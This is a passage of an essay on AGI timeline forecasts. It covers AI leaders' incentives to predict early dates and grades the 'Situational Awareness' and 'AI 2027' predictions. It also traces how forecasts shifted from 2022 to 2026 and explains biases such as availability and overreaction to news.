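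But an outcome can easily fall within a range that wide, and the factor can be calculated only for predicted events that have happened. Musk's 20 months have already stretched to 32, and nobody knows what the final figure will be. The rule also comes from a period when AI was improving unusually fast. In a slower period, the same leaders' forecasts might have been far too early, as carmakers' were in the 2010s. The rule also seems to fail for the economy as a whole. Nearly two years after Altman's forecast, most companies still had no agents doing a noticeable share of their work.

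### Reasons to name an early date

AI developers need to raise enormous sums before they have products that could repay them, so an early date for AGI is also an argument for investing. Altman made this link himself in February 2025, when he argued that the economic value of AI rises much faster than its intelligence, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Morris reports that xAI was asking investors for billions at a valuation of $18 billion when Musk gave his 2025 date. OpenAI announced its research goals on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. As with the carmakers, the timing alone doesn't prove that the need for money motivated these announcements.

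Bold dates also help with recruitment. In a July 2022 post called "Helion Needs You", Altman wrote that Helion, a fusion company he had invested in, was "on pace in 2024" to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put in. The post ended with links to four engineering jobs. Helion didn't reach that point in 2024.

Leaders also have a better reason for expecting AI sooner than other people do. They see models months before release and watch their own staff use them. Amodei introduced his forecast about code by describing what Anthropic was already finding. Such knowledge should help most with forecasts about the leader's own company a few months ahead, and those forecasts did best. It is of little use for predicting how fast banks or hospitals will change the way they work.

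Some incentives discourage company leaders from predicting near dates. A company that says it is close to automating AI research invites regulation, and a leader who is badly wrong in public looks foolish. In March 2025 Amodei said that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". Redwood Research adds that Anthropic especially needs to be believed, because its plan for reducing the dangers of AI depends partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

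### When people remember only the winner

Forecasters who want attention can gain from making a bold forecast even if they think it is probably wrong. Suppose that a hundred commentators all privately give AGI a 10% chance of arriving next year. Each must publicly predict "yes" or "no", and those who are right share the public's attention equally. If 99 say no, each of them can expect 0.9/99, or about 0.9% of the attention. The one who says yes has a 10% chance of getting all of it, and so can expect 10%.

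Others will therefore switch to "yes" until both answers have the same expected reward per person. With ten people saying yes and ninety saying no, that is 0.1/10 and 0.9/90, or 1% in both cases. Ten people then predict AGI next year, although none of them thinks it more than 10% likely. If it arrives, they will look like the only ones who expected it.

A Brier score, where lower is better, would remove the temptation to exaggerate. Someone who believed the probability was 10% would expect a score of 0.09 for saying so and 0.90 for announcing certainty. But company leaders don't get Brier scores. A bold forecast that fails does them little harm if people forget it, and US courts may treat it as harmless puffery. Where a miss would be harmful and everyone else is cautious, the same concern for reputation pushes forecasts toward the consensus, as it did for the energy experts who feared ridicule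 if they predicted very cheap solar power.

People who judge forecasters by their most spectacular success may choose the wrong ones. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

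Suppose inflation jumps in five quarters out of a hundred. A careful forecaster predicts a jump twice and is right once. Another forecaster overreacts to every hint, predicts forty jumps and is right about four. The second has four times as many successes, but has been wrong in 37 quarters (36 false alarms and one missed jump), against five for the first. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, so most of the correct predictions come from people who overreact.

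In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview about the research, Denrell (2013) describes survey data in which the analyst who correctly called the most extreme events, six in all, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

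The evidence has limits. A critic at Daily Speculations complained that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the study measured accuracy in an unfamiliar way. Inflation also usually stays near the consensus forecast, so anyone who often predicts extremes for it will usually be wrong. But consensus forecasts of AI's abilities have repeatedly been too slow, and a forecaster who expected much faster progress would often have been closer to the truth.

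A single success is poor evidence of skill. In July 2025, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would solve major mathematical problems. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one would want to see all his earlier forecasts, including the misses, before giving his next date extra weight.

### Incentives or sincere belief

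People can make extreme forecasts without a motive. Denrell chose the newspaper's economists because they had nothing to gain from optimism, and some of them made extreme forecasts anyway. The heads of AI companies could likewise be sincere and still predict dates that are too early.

Amodei probably believes his dates. He says he has expected larger models to keep improving since about 2019, before Anthropic existed. He also hedges more than his critics suggest, though hedges protect a forecaster as well as inform listeners. Incentives better explain what he did after the deadline. He told Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true", which is hard to attribute to an honest forecasting error because the facts were available inside his own company. This worried Redwood Research more than the forecast itself did.

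Musk's record doesn't show whether he is an incurable optimist or a salesman, since either would keep naming a date one or two years away. He ended his Davos appearance by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". He was talking about attitude, but someone who lives by that rule has little reason to correct his dates when they prove wrong.

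At Davos, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, stood by a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and thought that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. Google can fund DeepMind's research from its profits, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have had to persuade outside investors. His later date is therefore what one would expect if fundraising shortens forecasts, although he may simply read the evidence differently. But the need for money can hardly explain why his forecast is about two decades earlier than the expert panel's, even allowing for the panel's different definition of AGI.

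Part of that gap may come from who runs AI companies. People who thought AGI was fifty years off had little reason to found one, and investors had little reason to back them. Each leader can therefore be sincere while the group's forecasts are biased toward early dates, and checking whether a particular leader is lying would not reveal that bias. AI Impacts suggested a similar bias among AGI researchers.

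More forecasts with clear criteria would help. In a post, Redwood Research asked Anthropic for predictions three to twelve months ahead about, for example, which software tasks AI will do alone and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Redwood promised to praise leaders who made such predictions, because it feared that criticism would teach them to avoid claims that anyone could check. It said the next test of Anthropic's candor will be whether the company promptly admits it was wrong if "powerful AI" does not arrive by its expected date of early 2027.

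## Two scenarios that pointed to 2027

The heads of AI companies rarely explained how they had arrived at their dates. Two longer works explained their reasoning, and both pointed to 2027. They also made enough specific predictions about the preceding years for people to start grading them before then.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", using AGI to mean models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He gave no probability, and the phrase could fit anything from 20% to 70%.

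Aschenbrenner extended two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, contributed a similar factor. Together they gave a tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner thought a jump of roughly that size had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argued that another such jump by 2027, helped by turning chatbots into agents that could use tools, would produce an AI able to do the work of an AI researcher. Copies of it would then improve AI faster and faster, in an "intelligence explosion" that he placed between 2027 and 2029.

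So far the trends have held up. Nathan Delisle's audit in June 2025 found that growth roughly matched the essay, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude (about half a year's growth) above or below the trend line. Investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. A mid-2026 scorecard of eight predictions rated both trends as on track, along with his forecast that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The verdict on that forecast is the weakest because it relies heavily on test scores.

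The same scorecard lists one prediction as wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected freely downloadable models to fade because the leading companies would keep their best algorithms secret, giving the United States a lasting lead. By mid-2026 Chinese open models were only three to six months behind and much cheaper. Some readers correctly objected that the best models are still closed. But Aschenbrenner wanted governments to guard AI secrets because he thought this would deny rivals the technology, and a lead of a few months only delays them.

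Revenue was also behind schedule. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI sales of about $100 billion a year, but Jamie Harris's evaluation in March 2026 put them at about $60 billion by the most generous estimate. Harris also noted that models had reached the expected test scores without the shocking leap that the essay described.

The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a formal US government AI project by 2027 or 2028 are still unresolved. The forecasts for computing and investment have earned good grades, but those grades are little evidence about either prediction. Unlike computing power, the scale from preschooler to researcher has no units, so computing and investment could grow exactly on schedule without producing an AI at the researcher level.

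### "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to speed up its research. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, drawing on trends, expert feedback and about 25 role-playing exercises. The last column of the table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

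| Date in the scenario | Main development | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants automate routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | A new model nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheap version | Not given |
| August 2027 | The White House realises what is happening | 25 times |
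| September 2027 | AI is better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

In March, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. But its research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still take computing power and the AI is not yet good at choosing which ones to run. Over the following months it learns to choose them well, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent.

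The team thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario. When Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, addressed whether they really expected such speed in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), his answer was "Sort of no". The team members' medians were all later than 2027, but they kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. The chance of the whole story happening as told is far smaller.

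Most readers could easily have missed this. The year was in the title, and the later chapters had months for headings. On their website, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story "our best guess" and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". Almost a million people visited the site within a few weeks, but the authors added a clarifying note there only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In April 2026, the Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* still referred to "one year to go until that prophesied AGI moment".

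A story can also make its events seem more likely than they are. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break in relations would occur. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break accompanied by an invasion is only one way a break could happen. *AI 2027* has dozens of such details, including a Chinese theft of OpenBrain's model in February 2027, which make the story easier to imagine but reduce the chance that all of it will come true.

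### Measuring the pace of progress

The same details make the scenario easier to check. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a test score, the simplest calculation divides the observed change by the predicted one:

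pace = (actual − start) / (predicted − start)

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Progress was therefore (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72), or about 0.19, times the predicted pace.

This figure depends heavily on which score is used. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review, gave the same model a score of 80%, probably from runs that allowed several attempts at each problem. Using that score would raise the pace to 0.62. The review concluded that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions had nearly come true, about a month late.

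Comparing logarithms makes more sense for quantities that grow by multiplication. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $1 trillion during 2025, while OpenAI's actual valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion. Measured in dollars, growth was 200/700, or 0.29, of what the scenario predicted. Measured in logarithms, it was log(500/300) / log(1000/300), or 0.42. The authors' figure was 0.44.

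The main results from February varied a great deal:

| Measure | Result compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Far behind |
| Valuation of the leading company | 0.44 of the pace |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 1.04 or 0.66 of the pace |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace |
| Revenue of the leading company | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion a year, against $18 billion |
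| AI's speed-up of AI research | Well behind |

Progress on METR's time horizon is given as two figures because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model actually implied for a superhuman coder in March 2027.

Research speed-up got its low grade because the authors decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By the end of the year, AI was helping about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start. AI Futures Project said in a reply to readers that this arguably made the grade too harsh, since AI's help had grown considerably during 2025. But the forecast included the starting level, which was wrong.

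The scenario's most interesting success was its revenue forecast, which was only about 10% too low for the largest company. This was a much smaller error than the AI Digest respondents made, even though the scenario predicted faster progress on coding tests than actually occurred.

Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised the numbers as a pace of about 65%. They averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Averaging all 15 predictions without grouping them would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. These figures were higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it.

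In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%, with 75% as its main figure. It had also changed which predictions it counted, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. It dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which had been far behind, and the late-2025 computing figures, which had mostly been on pace.

The biggest numerical miss in August was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors had chosen. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", also matched events poorly. The authors saw no sign that China had started merging its AI companies' research or was sending most of its new chips to one site, as the chapter describes. They also doubted that American companies had reached the level of security the scenario described. Their prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind was about right, as the measured gap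 was about seven months.

### What a 75% pace does to a date

To convert a pace into a date, the authors divide the time from the scenario's publication to an event by the pace. Their main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In the scenario, this arrives around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after April 2025. At a 75% pace, it would take 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. The table applies the same rule to other events and paces.

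| Event | Scenario | At 90% | At 75% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| AGI announced | July 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | September 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 | June 2029 |

On this arithmetic, even a 65% pace delays superintelligence by only about a year and a half. But the rule assumes that everything in the story slows down by the same proportion, including the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The first year and a half hardly tests that assumption. In the scenario, AI is making research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Even at that speed throughout, the 21 months before January 2027 would contain only 40 months' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms, compared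 with about 50 months' worth in September 2027 alone.

The rule can give dates that are far too early. For example, a milestone might need 60 months of research at today's speed. A forecaster who expects AI to double the speed of research every six months would predict it in about 18 months. If AI doesn't help at all, the first six months bring 6 months' worth of progress instead of the expected 8.7, a pace of 69%. Dividing 18 months by 0.69 gives a new estimate of 26 months, but the milestone will take 60. The rule can also give dates that are too late if AI's help arrives slowly at first and then grows faster than the forecaster expected.

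The authors' models depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. One setting controls whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier than the last. A critic who changed it to make every doubling equally hard got a forecast of 2042 for an automated coder.

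A simpler calculation, added for August 2026, is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But the starting value is uncertain. A METR study found a multiple of 1.2 at most, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

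The comparison with the scenario changed again in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part of the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, when they had put the overall pace at 75%, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The new estimate may be wrong, though. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

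The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts were moving in the right direction but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warned that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift the dates, and that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is not a good plan.

### Can a scenario be right but slow?

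Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should write a detailed scenario, check later whether events are roughly following it, and, if they are, measure the pace and adjust the dates. On this view, *AI 2027* has been useful even though its dates were too early, because it described unreliable consumer agents alongside much better coding agents, and both appeared.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, correctly predicted much of the following four years. Two of the three errors Alexander lists were dates that were too late. The scenario put US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The third error was a wave of AI propaganda that had not materialised. Kokotajlo's scenarios therefore don't show a consistent bias towards early dates, although two scenarios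 are hardly enough to tell.

Critics reply that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027, and in the second it takes over research and then most office work within months. They argue that getting the first right doesn't make the second likely, because jobs include many awkward tasks that tests don't measure. One critic added that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect AI to spread slowly make much the same predictions about the period before AI is very strong. Lifland answered that useful evidence would appear sooner, but that people would have to look for it and interpret it carefully. The AI Digest survey supports the critic, at least on benchmarks.

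Kokotajlo's method could also excuse too much, because it doesn't fix in advance how slow a scenario can be before it counts as wrong. At a 20% pace, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2038, and someone could still say that events were following the path, even though anyone who had prepared for 2027 would have been badly misled. A 75% pace is a much smaller error, and a delay from late 2027 to late 2028 might not matter to a government deciding whether to prepare at all. But a bet on AGI by the end of 2027 would lose, since the July announcement would slip to April 2028.

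## Expected dates that moved with the news, 2022 to 2026

Forecasters who publish dates for AGI sometimes revise them by several years within a few months. Since 2022, many have revised their dates in the same direction at about the same time, often soon after a well-known AI release. They may have been learning from good evidence or giving too much weight to the latest AI news. The difference matters because some prominent forecasters adopted 2027 as their expected date only in November 2026.

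### Earlier dates, 2022 to early 2025

Metaculus has the most useful history, because everyone there answers the same question. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its forecasters thought in 2020 that AGI was about 50 years away, but by early 2025 their median forecast was 2031. Metaculus also asks about a weaker form of AGI, a single system that can do things like solve SAT mathematics problems from a picture and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast for this weaker form moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 in 2022, and to January 2026 about a year later.

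Part of the shift toward earlier dates seems to have come before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though people usually credit ChatGPT for it. Readers who plotted Metaculus's forecasts saw a steep drop in the expected date of AGI early in 2022. Google announced its language model PaLM that spring, and OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2, but the data were too noisy to tie the drop to a particular month. One reader calculated that the expected date was getting 16 years earlier every year, and that on this trend AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023.

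AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Their median date for machines that do every task better or more cheaply than people went from 2060 to 2047. Their date for AI writing simple Python code went from about 2027 to 2025, though 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably do this already in 2023. ChatGPT and its much more capable successor, GPT-4, both came out between the two surveys, so it's unclear from the surveys which of them changed researchers' minds. The difference matters because ChatGPT ran on a model similar to ones OpenAI already offered to programmers, so researchers should have learned much less from its release than the public did. Researchers still thought some advances were unlikely to come soon. In the 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%.

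In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, also forecast earlier dates than it had in 2022. According to Sarma and colleagues, the group now gave a 28% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of about 2043.

The median of a crowd can move because new people join it, and ChatGPT brought many people to the subject, so some of these changes may not be changes of mind. To avoid this problem, the forecasting company FutureSearch followed individuals.

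### Later in 2025, earlier again in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasts from 13 researchers and company leaders, plus Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, from 2023 to April 2026. Everyone on the chart had given at least two dated forecasts with some indication of uncertainty. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date made it earlier.

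The chart is good evidence of which way the forecasts moved, but not of how far. A companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, explains that its author rounded the forecasts to four points in time, guessed some of the ranges and accepted definitions of AGI that were only roughly similar. Some forecasters also changed their own definitions between forecasts.

Metaculus forecasts shifted in the same way as the individuals' forecasts. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, with both dates two years later than a year earlier.

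Forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 for several reasons. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, said many people had noticed how uneven AI's abilities were and how slowly the real world changes (Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). But the AI Futures Project's dates also moved later because its new model used a more cautious estimate of how much AI would speed up research. A forecaster who finds a flaw in a model should change the date even if nothing has happened in the world. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports the new model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

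The group published its new model on 31 December 2025, and newspapers reported the delay in January. By then the lull was probably over. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, described progress in coding agents as faster than expected "over the last 3-5 months", a period that began before or around the December post. The table shows how the two lead forecasters' medians moved. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

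| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models, both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. He may well have been right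 about the model, but a striking product could distort this kind of estimate.

In August, AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier.

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed their views much less than the forecasters on FutureSearch's chart. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. News over the same months moved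 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates by more than a year.

### METR's report and the November update

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a speed-up of this size was "very unexpected". In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They published in a hurry because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

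Other forecasters changed their minds in the same weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #194* (2026). Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He told readers to prepare also for the possibility that life would look mostly normal in 2029.

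The writer Ramez Naam presented evidence pointing the other way that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he argued that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Someone who read only Naam's data would have expected a very different date from someone who read only METR's report. But the two don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different companies and measure different things. An AI that fails at most long tasks could still speed up research by doing a great many short ones.

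### How fresh news can distort a forecast

Psychologists have a well-tested account of how vivid news can mislead people. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Participants who were asked to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

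Salience is how easily something comes to mind, whether because it was recent, vivid or widely reported. A forecaster can recall an AI that won a mathematics medal last month more easily than the many offices where AI changed nothing, since nobody reported on those. Relying on what comes to mind easily can also make dates too late, for example when people have spent months reading about disappointing products.

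Availability alone doesn't tell us how far news should move a forecast or how long the effect should last. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a more exact theory in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018), which they developed to explain booms and busts in lending. In their theory, people overweight whatever outcomes recent news has made more likely. If the correct probability of an outcome was P(old) before the news and is P(new) after it, a person gives the outcome a weight of

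P(new) × (P(new) / P(old))^θ

and then scales the weights of all the outcomes so that they add up to 1. The number θ measures the strength of the bias. At zero the person is rational.

Suppose that news correctly raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 20%, and that θ is 1. The weight for arrival is 0.2 × (0.2/0.1) = 0.40, and the weight for no arrival is 0.8 × (0.8/0.9) = 0.71. After scaling the weights to sum to 1, the forecaster announces 0.40/1.11, or 36%. The forecast moves in the right direction, but by 26 points instead of 10. If no more news arrives, the old and new probabilities are both 20% in the next period, so the bias disappears and the forecast returns to 20%.

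We can therefore test the theory by checking whether forecasts jump too far after big news and then drift back even if nothing has gone wrong. A rational forecaster would also change a forecast in quiet months if news was due and didn't come, but wouldn't expect in advance that the forecast would drift back.

The AI Digest survey is the closest thing to an experiment on this. Its median FrontierMath forecast rose from about 10% to about 50% after OpenAI announced o3's score. The result was close to 40%, so the median rose by about 40 points when 30 would have been right. This overshoot of a third may not be overreaction, because the later forecasters were different people who had also started from too high a score. Even so, the announcement reduced the error from 30 points to 10, so people who ignored it would have done worse.

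Forecasters' move to later dates in 2025 also fits the theory, since it followed the excitement over o3 and other reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But the move could also have been rational, because progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027*, and forecasters who had expected more progress should have moved their dates later. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how much progress each forecaster had expected for 2025.

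In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Yueran Ma found that individual economic forecasters usually overreacted to news, while the average of their forecasts underreacted. Each forecaster responds too strongly to the news he or she has noticed but misses some of what others have noticed, so the average moves too little. The same could be true of AI, with individuals overreacting while survey medians still lag behind events.

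### When a large change is right

Major news should change a forecast a lot, so a large jump isn't evidence of bias. The right size for the change depends on how much more likely the news was if AGI is near than if it isn't.

Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster gave a 20% chance to a "fast" world, in which AI was about to accelerate its own development, and 80% to a "slow" one. In the fast world, a report like METR's had a 50% chance of appearing by November, and in the slow world it had a 4% chance. When it appears, the probability of the fast world should become

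(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.76

On these assumptions, moving from 20% to 76% in three months is correct, though it would look like an overreaction. If METR could easily have reached the same estimate by mistake, so that such a report had a 20% chance even in the slow world, the forecast should rise only to 38%. Most of the argument about November is therefore about METR's reliability. METR had unusual access, but its estimate had a wide range, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of what might hold progress back.

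Mowshowitz objected that people should have moved their dates long before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that he was surprised by how many people found the report surprising. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that their research was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, whereas the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought that anyone who made a major change in November was probably right to do so, but must have made a mistake earlier.

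This doesn't follow from the size of the change alone. A forecaster who gave something a 4% chance for good reasons will have to change a lot on the one occasion in 25 when it happens. But Mowshowitz's point about the earlier evidence is good, because someone who had accepted the figure of 1.5 in September would have had much less to learn from a figure of about 2 in November. The best defense of the large change is that companies gain from claiming rapid progress, and many readers had discounted their claims for that reason. An outside organisation's agreement therefore gave them new information, even though the number was not very new. The change may also look more sudden than it was. The AI Futures Project publishes only about once a quarter, so a gradual change between August and November would appear as a single step.

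Mowshowitz also criticized overreaction, writing in *AI #194* that there had been "too much updating" and that catching up explained only part of it. The same people can underreact for months and then overreact when they finally notice. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a related pattern, in which people in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they will tend to overreact to a single product launch and underreact to a well-established trend.

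Isshiki, a Japanese technology editor who had followed deep learning for years, underreacted to ChatGPT. When it came out, he thought people were making too much fuss, because he could see how it continued earlier work. He later decided it had been a major turning point.

### The excess-movement test

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing how strong each piece of news was. Rational people change their minds because they are learning, so those who change them a lot should also be learning a lot. Someone who keeps swinging between confidence and doubt without getting any closer to certainty is probably reacting to noise.

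Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to an event. The forecaster's movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50% and is zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, a bet that two coins will both land heads starts with a 25% chance of winning, so the starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The first coin is equally likely to land either way, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

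The proof is short. If the probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

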